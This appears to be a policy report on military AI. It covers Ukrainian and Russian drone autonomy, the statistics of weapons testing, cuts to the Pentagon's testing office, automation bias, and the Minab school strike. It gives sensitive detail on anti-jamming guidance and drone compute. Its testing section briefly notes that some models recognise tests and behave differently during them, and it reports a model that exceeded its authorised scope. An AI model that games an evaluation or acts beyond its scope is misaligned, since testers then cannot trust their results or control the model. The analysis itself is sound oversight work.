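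Running a small model on each drone would reduce the bandwidth needed. If each drone sent only a 200-byte message every second with the type and position of what it had detected, all 100 would need 0.16 megabits a second, 1,250 times less than the video. But a model or analyst in the rear could not then check the pictures or notice something the small model had missed.

Ukraine's Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for low-flying aircraft and missiles, processes the sound at each station in a computer the size of a shoebox. It sends on the threat's type, location and direction, which appear in the Delta battlefield system within about 12 seconds. A station costs around $500. Because microphones give off no signal, radar crews can leave their radars off until they receive an alert.

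Delta also shows that bandwidth is less of a problem further back. According to CSIS, Delta takes in tens of terabytes of data a day. Even 10 terabytes a day averages more than 900 megabits a second, but that traffic comes from all over the country and does not have to pass through one frontline radio.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's attack drones show that a force can gain a lot from very little computing. With terminal guidance, a pilot still flies the drone towards the target by video. In the version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot selects a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline.

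The company's current module, TFL-1, takes over for the last 500 metres, according to the newsletter Ukraine’s Arms Monitor. A jammer that protects a circle of 200 or 300 metres therefore starts to work too late. If the pilot loses the signal earlier, the module can hold the drone's course until the signal returns.

The module is cheap, at $50 to $100 according to CSIS and around $70 in October 2025 according to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication. Steckler gives $300 but seems to have confused the module with another product. The article he links to gives that price for one that outlines Shahed drones on a thermal image but leaves the steering to the pilot.

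CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone has an independent chance *p* of success, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The improvement would cut that average from 5–10 drones to fewer than two. This is roughly consistent with CSIS's finding that crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine they used to need.

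The estimate warrants caution. It comes from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology. Highly skilled pilots gain less because they already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand. A drone also counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", where it may disable a tank without destroying it.

Terminal guidance also helps only drones that get close enough to use it. If jamming or crashes stopped half of all drones on the way, even perfect guidance could not raise the overall rate above 50 percent. The estimate is therefore plausible only if most drones survive the approach, or if it excludes those that do not.

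The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module makes missions two to four times as likely to succeed and adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost. DroneXL calculates that this would cut the cost of each successful strike by roughly 40 to 70 percent, but notes that no independent test supports the company's numbers. Even a much smaller gain would cover the module's $70 price.

Ukraine has adopted drones with AI features quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. DroneXL reports that by October 2025 terminal guidance was standard across Ukraine's first-person-view fleet. In July 2026 it reported that soldiers could order autonomous features with reward points.

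Russia has taken a similar approach with the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. After a pilot locks on to a target, the drone's software tracks it as a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank or a car. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

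### Cables and stored maps

Crews adopted fibre-optic cables to get round jamming. The cables need no AI, but their weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can fly. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use them, so some crews evidently still prefer having a pilot control the drone by cable to relying on the AI that a small drone can carry.

Drones that attack refineries 1,000 km away cannot be controlled by cable. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border, where satellite navigation is unreliable. Some carry a computer that compares the ground below with stored satellite and terrain data, and they follow a planned route of more than 1,000 points. This method works less well for small drones that fly low, because their cameras' view of the ground differs from the satellite images. CSIS found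 in 2025 that operators of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for most of the successful strikes on Russian refineries, still flew the final approach mainly by hand.

### Flying without a pilot

The V2U may be the first drone in the war to operate without a pilot. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the generation before the T5000, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available vision network. Published versions of YOLOv5 have about 2 million to 140 million parameters, so even the largest version's parameters take up less than 0.3 GB at 16 bits each.

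V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link, so nobody could have steered them after launch. This contradicts Steckler's statement that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, unless he counts the crew who prepare and launch the drone. His statement seems right about the great majority of drones in Ukraine.

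The missing modem shows that the V2U can fly alone, but not that it chooses targets well. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart on their own. A month earlier the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), but nobody seems to have published a hit rate for them.

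Bondar also recounts a report from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She treats this as evidence that the group made its own decision. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

The evidence on V2U swarms is also uncertain. Groups of six or seven reportedly fly in formation and take evasive action when air defences bring one down. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though she says this cannot be confirmed. Drones that coordinated by sight would have no radio link between them to jam, but each would need enough computing power to interpret what the others were doing.

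The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people often use "swarm" for basic coordination or visual identification, and that real swarms need communications that survive jamming. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded one. In August 2026, Steckler still considered swarming immature.

Forecasts of full autonomy have become more cautious. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* reported that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, expected individual demonstrations by the end of 2025. His company, which has little reason to understate the prospects of the autonomy it sells, later told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would reduce pilots' workload over the next two or three years without replacing them, and that it might perform some standardised missions alone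 within five to ten years.

### How far better models and bigger machines help

Small computers can do more as small models improve. If a new model does the same job with half the parameters, it needs half the memory and its maximum speed in tokens per second doubles. The Fourth Law's newer TFL-2 module, which calculates when to release a bomb and then releases it, runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists.

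Progress may be slower on harder problems. Steckler cites studies suggesting that the type of vision model usually fitted to drones has generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks. He expects tasks such as telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one to need more sophisticated models, which strain a small computer. Models in data centres will also keep improving, so a unit at the front may always have worse AI than its headquarters, though this matters only for tasks that need the better model.

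Larger machines avoid much of the problem. A ship or jet aircraft could easily supply the 650 watts that five T5000s might use, and a truck could carry them to a forward command post. In a 2024 demonstration, Shield AI's V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone much larger than a first-person-view quadcopter, flew 95 km into contested territory with software for navigating without GPS. It found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. But a force cannot afford to lose aircraft like this as freely as the $480 quadcopter that The Fourth Law sells with TFL-1 installed.

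Much of the computing can also happen before launch. A Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he usually receives a 15-to-20-page plan describing the mission minute by minute. A large model in a data centre could help write such a plan, and the drone would need to carry only the route. Developers can use the same data centre to improve the small models at the front. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings. They then train their model to recognise the drone and update every station remotely.

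CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in June 2026, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. On this view, counting only the AI on board a drone understates what AI contributes to a strike. The argument is convincing for a refinery, which does not move. It is weaker for a missile launcher that may move while the drone is on its way, because the drone must then search on its own or wait for a message that may not arrive.

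The limit is therefore tightest when a cheap drone has lost its link and must make a difficult judgment within seconds, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. A more capable model in a data centre could not help then unless someone fitted the same ability into a few gigabytes. The larger model could still help choose where to send the drone, and a $70 module could guide the drone over the last 500 metres.

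## Testing before use

Operational testing is meant to find problems before a force depends on the equipment. A guidance module that works well for its engineers, for example, may fail when a tired soldier launches a drone in the rain under enemy jamming. In these tests, typical military users try a system under realistic combat conditions, and testers judge whether it does its job (effectiveness) and whether ordinary units can operate and maintain it (suitability). According to Steckler, American law requires such tests for weapons, equipment and munitions. He cites a RAND estimate that test and evaluation accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

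### Why learned systems are hard to test

Testers cannot try every input to either conventional software or a learned system. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, so engineers can read the code, see where the rules change and concentrate their tests there. A large neural network's behaviour comes from its training examples, and nobody can yet read its weights in this way, so testers have to infer from the cases they try how it will behave in all the others.

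Each added condition multiplies the number of cases to test. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, ten kinds of terrain, 20 types of target and five kinds of camouflage make 20,000 combinations. A detector that recognises tanks in forests and tanks in fog may still miss a tank in a foggy forest. An enemy can also introduce a new kind of camouflage after testing ends.

Performance also changes with conditions. Maven's algorithms had been in use for years when they failed on snow and tanks in Ukraine. A good laboratory score is also weak evidence of how well a smaller version of the model, made to fit on a drone, will perform, so testers have to test that smaller version.

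Updates make testing harder because each one changes the system that testers examined. Engineers can often confine a change in conventional code to one part of a program, but retraining a neural network may alter its behaviour anywhere. Training cars on crash data, for example, taught them to swerve into new crashes. Even careful updates to established weapons can go wrong, and THAAD failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

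### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean trials, testers can work out how large *p* would have to be for that result to have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

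because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean ones.

Whether they can afford that many trials depends on what each one uses up. The costs below are calculated on the assumption that each trial destroys one weapon, priced at $480 for The Fourth Law's quadcopter and $2.6 million for a JASSM missile.

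| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost in quadcopters | Cost in missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | $14,000 | $78 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $144,000 | $780 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $1.4 million | $7.8 billion |

Few weapons need to meet the strictest standard for every kind of failure. A missile that misses one time in ten is still useful, but a drone that attacks its own side that often is not. The acceptable error rate also depends on how often a system is used. If Maven really can process 5,000 targets a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce five errors a day at full capacity.

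The table is also optimistic because it assumes no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need roughly 4,700 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Even good systems will often fail at least once during testing. A system with a true failure rate of one in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

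The rule also fails if the trials are not independent or do not resemble combat. A thousand frames of video from one flight are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because the light, the terrain and the target barely change. And 3,000 failure-free trials in a desert do not bound the failure rate in snow.

However, testers usually know something about a weapon before they test it. The 3/*n* rule doesn't account for earlier tests of components or the record of a similar weapon, which can justify fewer trials. Such knowledge helps less when a new version of a learned system may behave differently from the last. At ten trials a day, a team would complete 900 in one of Maven's 90-day development cycles, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 300. If an update then changes the model, those trials are evidence about the old version, which is no longer in use.

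### What simulation can add

Simulation lowers the cost of trials. A team can run a million simulated flights without losing a drone, repeat them all after each update, and include situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Replaying recorded video has similar advantages for testing software that only detects objects. Simulation is especially good for finding failures, since one simulated crash can show engineers where to look for a fault in the real system.

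A clean simulated record is weaker evidence, because every run shares the simulator's mistakes. Suppose that the simulator represents most real situations perfectly but leaves out a share *m* of them, and that the system might fail in every one it leaves out. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound on the real failure rate is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 3/*n*.

If *m* is 1 percent, a million simulated runs without a failure leave the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 percent, ten times too high to show fewer than one failure in 1,000. A billion runs would barely lower it. Testers can reduce *m* only by comparing the simulator with the world, which again requires live trials. For a war with China, they would also have to guess how Chinese forces would jam and deceive the system.

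A further problem is that some frontier models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. If a model recognises 90 percent of its trials as tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in combat, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence of how it would behave in combat. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. Tests can still catch serious faults. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

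### How far testing causes the delay

THAAD took sixteen years to go from contract to fielding, and failed tests account for many of those years. But Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control caused the failures. Skipping the tests would have given the Army interceptors sooner, but it could not have relied on them to stop a missile. Most of that delay therefore seems to have come from engineering problems rather than the testing itself.

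The MQ-8C Fire Scout, a crewless helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, is a better example for sceptics of testing. Commanders declared an urgent need in 2011, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of development and operational and safety assessments. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it. The dates do not show how much of the six years went to testing and how much to fixing the problems that tests found. The accidents suggest that the assessments were not too strict, though they may have been too slow for a system the Navy used for only five years.

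Steckler gives three examples of American equipment fielded with too little testing. The United States rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it was highly prone to failure, and the Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. He also blames limited initial testing for how poorly the Switchblade, an attack drone, performed against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

Ukraine has nevertheless sped up its approvals with apparent success. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk that new equipment would fail at the front, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

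A simple comparison explains why this can be sensible. Suppose that a month's use of a system is worth *V*, that testing takes *t* months, and that it has a probability *q* of catching a defect that would otherwise do harm *H*. Testing is worth the wait if

*qH* > *tV*.

For a cheap drone in a war of survival, *V* is high because more lives and territory are lost every month without it, and *H* is low because a failure usually means only a missed target and the loss of a few hundred dollars. The pilot sees the failure at once and can switch to a different model. For a missile defence system in peacetime, *V* is lower and *H* may be a destroyed city. A defect might also stay hidden until the first day of a war, when nobody has time to replace the system.

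Ukraine also benefits from the number of drones it uses, which Steckler puts at roughly 9,000 a day. A module fitted to a tenth of them would complete 3,000 flights in less than four days, under conditions that no test range could match. Ukraine has in effect moved much of its testing to the front, where soldiers bear the risk. American forces cannot do the same in peacetime, because no enemy is jamming thousands of their drones every day.

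The method also depends on a person choosing the target, as a pilot still does with most of these drones. A drone that chose its own targets could kill friendly soldiers or civilians before anyone withdrew it, so *H* would be much higher even if the drone cost no more. Steckler thinks this is one reason Ukraine has relaxed testing for pilot-assisted drones without adopting fully autonomous ones at scale.

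### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing. Congress created the office in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), legislators feared that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

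Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. He argued in a Department of Defense memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that went beyond what the law required and made it harder to get the best systems to the troops quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

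Steckler reports that the order cut the office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. An official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff cut at "more than 50%". That figure covers civilians and military personnel, whose number would fall from 94 to 46, while the 74 percent figure probably also counts contractors.

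The case for the cuts is stronger than their size might suggest. If a service has already run a good test, a second review in Washington adds time and may add little else. Hegseth has also argued for accepting more risk when buying weapons. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he said moving too slowly was a greater danger to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. In terms of the comparison above, he thinks *V* is high even in peacetime because the United States is in a race.

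The critics reply that the second review matters because the service that wants a weapon has a reason to judge it leniently. Two former heads of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Warren wrote that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths and waste money.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the reorganisation a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes large cuts to civilian posts, including those of the officers who assess individual weapons, and concludes that the testing office lost capacity to oversee tests. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 before recovering to 45. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. If these counts are comparable,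 the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost four.

GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it had not confirmed a failure in the field. A year is a short time for one to appear, since many of the affected weapons were probably still in development. The cuts also may not produce the speed Hegseth wants. Steckler argues that the pace of human evaluators limits the validation of autonomous systems as much as technical progress does. If the law still requires an assessment, having fewer assessors could lengthen the wait for one.

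Outsiders will find it harder to judge the results. In August 2026 the office put its public reports, some of them years old, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card, although the law obliges it to publish its annual reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official reason, that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable for new reports, but adversaries have had years to copy the old ones. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that the department had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in spending.

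### What ten AI projects reported

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the Pentagon's policy of "responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The policy aims to speed up adoption by giving users reason to trust the systems. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations.

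GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. These uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. Officials had counted 378 uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers also predate Hegseth's "AI-first" memorandum, so they cannot show its effects.

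Nine of the ten had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance. But four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the policy's principles. The mismatch may be partly because some projects were at an early stage.

Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Testing is meant to find risks, so identifying them is not a failure. The survey does not show whether the other four teams had safe systems or had not looked hard enough.

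An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Without knowing what data a supplier used for training, testers may unknowingly test the model on the same images, and it will score better than it would on a new battlefield. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much military AI has to run.

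The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the department's components told GAO they had faced problems in that period that collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage in its Responsible AI Division, but had done neither by 22 October.

Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment. This may be the most worrying answer in the survey for a force that wants to approve AI quickly. Ukraine can approve a drone in two weeks because its pilots notice failures and stop using what does not work. An AI system that ranks targets or summarises intelligence can be wrong without visibly failing, so a short test before use is a reasonable risk only if someone keeps checking the results afterwards.

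## Trust and human approval in operations

People who keep checking an AI system's results learn where they can rely on it. Their trust is calibrated when they act on its output where it is usually right and check it elsewhere. Officers may ignore a good system because they trust it too little, or obey a bad one because they trust it too much. Excessive trust often comes from automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should make them question it.

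Suppose analysts have to identify 1,000 vehicles, 800 in clear weather and 200 in snow. On their own, the analysts are right 80 percent of the time in both conditions. An AI is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather but only 60 percent in snow.

| What the analysts do | Correct in clear weather | Correct in snow | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Always obey it | 760 | 120 | 880 |
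| Obey it only in clear weather | 760 | 160 | 920 |

Calibrated trust gains 120 correct identifications. Analysts who ignore the AI lose all of that gain, and those who always obey it lose a third. If the next 1,000 vehicles are all in snow, analysts who always obey will do worse than if they had no AI, getting 600 right instead of 800.

Maven's accuracy has varied even more than this. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The figures are old, and an inaccurate detector can still be useful for searching video that nobody has time to watch. But an analyst who accepted that version's labels without checking them would have made more mistakes than one who ignored them.

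### Who trusts AI too much

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

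If officers behave similarly, a short introduction to AI could make some of them trust it too much, and the Pentagon has recently given AI tools to many new users. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers may be more careful, or they may defer to AI more because they have less time.

Kreps expects some military operators to accept AI outputs to save time and others to insist on verification even when the system reports high confidence. She proposes common rules, under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require human review and a low one would require more information. Such rules work only if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that identifications marked 95 percent certain are right about 95 percent of the time, including in conditions such as snow.

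### A delayed update and two shootdowns

In 2024 American warships in the Middle East were defending themselves and merchant ships against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. A defence official told Steckler that one captain put off installing an AI-based software update during the fighting because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler sees this as a telling example of how a lack of doctrine and training erodes trust.

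The captain may well have been right. The story comes from one unnamed official, and Steckler does not report what the update did or how well it had performed in tests. If the update worked, the ship went without a better defence for a time. But new software can introduce faults, and a captain under missile attack has good reason to keep a system the crew knows. The captain was too cautious only if they had good evidence that the update was reliable.

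Excessive trust is better documented. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as missiles. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

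The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, and in 2005 it recommended giving crews more control. The crews had reason to trust the system, since it also intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion and a slow response to a real missile could have killed many soldiers. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so an error on one flight in 20,000 would be enough to produce two shootdowns, and few crews would have seen such an error beforehand.

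More human control does not always help. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

### The approval chain

Before an American force attacks a target, its staff normally confirm what the target is, check it against a list of protected sites, estimate the likely harm to civilians and take legal advice. A commander with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike. An armed drone also needs an approved flight schedule, a risk assessment, a radio frequency and airspace clear of other aircraft and artillery. Crews acting in self-defence can return fire without the normal targeting process. Steckler notes that nobody has yet written rules on whether an autonomous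 system could count as acting in self-defence.

Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These are recollections rather than averages, but they suggest that clearance times depend heavily on the rules in force, since communications had hardly worsened in between.

The wait for clearance also limits how much AI can speed up the process. If finding a target takes 20 minutes and clearance takes five, an AI that finds the target in one minute cuts the total from 25 minutes to six, which is about four times faster. If clearance takes an hour, the same AI cuts the total only from 80 minutes to 61.

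The number of strikes is less constrained, because several commanders can approve strikes at once. If each decision took ten minutes, seven commanders working round the clock could make the roughly 1,000 decisions needed for the first day of the Iran campaign. Higher output goals leave less time to consider each decision. If the 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell split the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

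### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons that could kill people also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described the directive as a way to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to stop them.

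The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose because it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The directive also does not treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon if a person makes the final choice of target, so the Pentagon can use Maven to prepare thousands of strikes without going through the directive's senior review.

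President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the 3 September deadline. Gallego worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions at a time when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen and Horowitz, points out that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. This makes it especially important that commanders can find and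 admit their own mistakes.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Pentagon investigators found that the strike killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. By March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026).

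The military has not published its full investigation, so most of what is known about the cause of the strike comes from anonymous officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

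Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

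The evidence about AI's role in the strike is mixed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed early speculation that AI had caused the attack. Bloomberg's sources later said that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

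These accounts can be reconciled. Some people failed to correct the database, and others may then have checked it less carefully because they assumed Maven would catch any mistakes. That would be automation bias even if Maven worked as Palantir designed it. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, personnel also trusted software too little when they disregarded its warnings.

It is still unclear whether an AI proposed or ranked the school as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports conflict with Manson's account that the language models do not find targets, and even if correct, they would not show that the school was among the targets suggested. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept final authority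 over what to strike. The public does not know who approved the strike on the school, how long that person had to decide or what information they saw.

Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, Egypt Independent reported. An official said the findings had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site.

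### How much approval to keep

Hegseth sees much of this process as slowing operations and wants it loosened, and has complained of "overbearing rules of engagement". He is clearly right in some cases. A missile heading for a city may leave a commander no time to deliberate, and Steckler accepts that full autonomy can save lives in such cases. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive permission. People also make fatal mistakes, so a machine that made fewer could protect civilians as well as save time.

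Steckler replies that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines would make governments more willing to use force and could speed up escalation. He thinks people should make moral decisions, such as how much harm to civilians is acceptable. He most wants to preserve a clear system of accountability. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, told senators in May that AI was not a replacement for human decision-making. Semafor adds that automation allows more strikes, so even a system with a lower error rate than people could kill more civilians.

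Defenders of human approval also argue that visible errors destroy trust and legitimacy. The response to the Minab strike supports the claim about legitimacy. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the strike, and a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. But there is little sign that the strike reduced trust in Maven among American commanders, who kept using it as the campaign struck some 12,000 more targets. The strike did lead Palantir to build tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

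A human made the final decision at Minab, and the missiles still hit a school. A person approving a strike can catch an error only if they have time to check and a source of information other than the one that caused it. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong entries and work independently, only 4 percent get past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. A force could therefore remove some duplicate approvals with little loss of safety, but an independent check of recent imagery would be worth keeping.

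Taking time to re-check a target is riskier when the target can move. A missile launcher may be gone in half an hour, but the building in Minab had been there for years. If re-checking a fixed site took an analyst 30 minutes, 50 analysts could re-check 1,000 sites in ten hours, and could do so before the war began.

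## Budgets, requirements and contracts

The Pentagon usually needs about two years to get money for a new kind of equipment. American officials have complained about this wait for decades. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration and Congress abolished or rewrote much of the process, and some early results are now public.

### From a stated need to a delivery

An American military purchase traditionally begins with a requirement, a formal description of what a new system must do. In the next step, programming, each service weighs the requirement against everything else it wants to pay for over the following five years. Officials at the Pentagon and the White House review the service's plan and turn its first year into part of the president's budget request, which is due in February. Congress then appropriates money for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. A contracting officer can hire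 a company only after that, and the company still has to make and deliver the product.

Suppose a command identifies a need in December 2026. The budget request for fiscal year 2028 is nearly complete by then, so the need would normally have to wait for the fiscal year 2029 request.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The command identifies the need |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Its service fits the need into the programme for fiscal year 2029 |
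| Autumn 2027 | The Pentagon and the White House review the programme |
| February 2028 | The president sends Congress the budget request |
| October 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins, and the money arrives if Congress has passed a budget |
| 2029 or later | The company makes its first deliveries |

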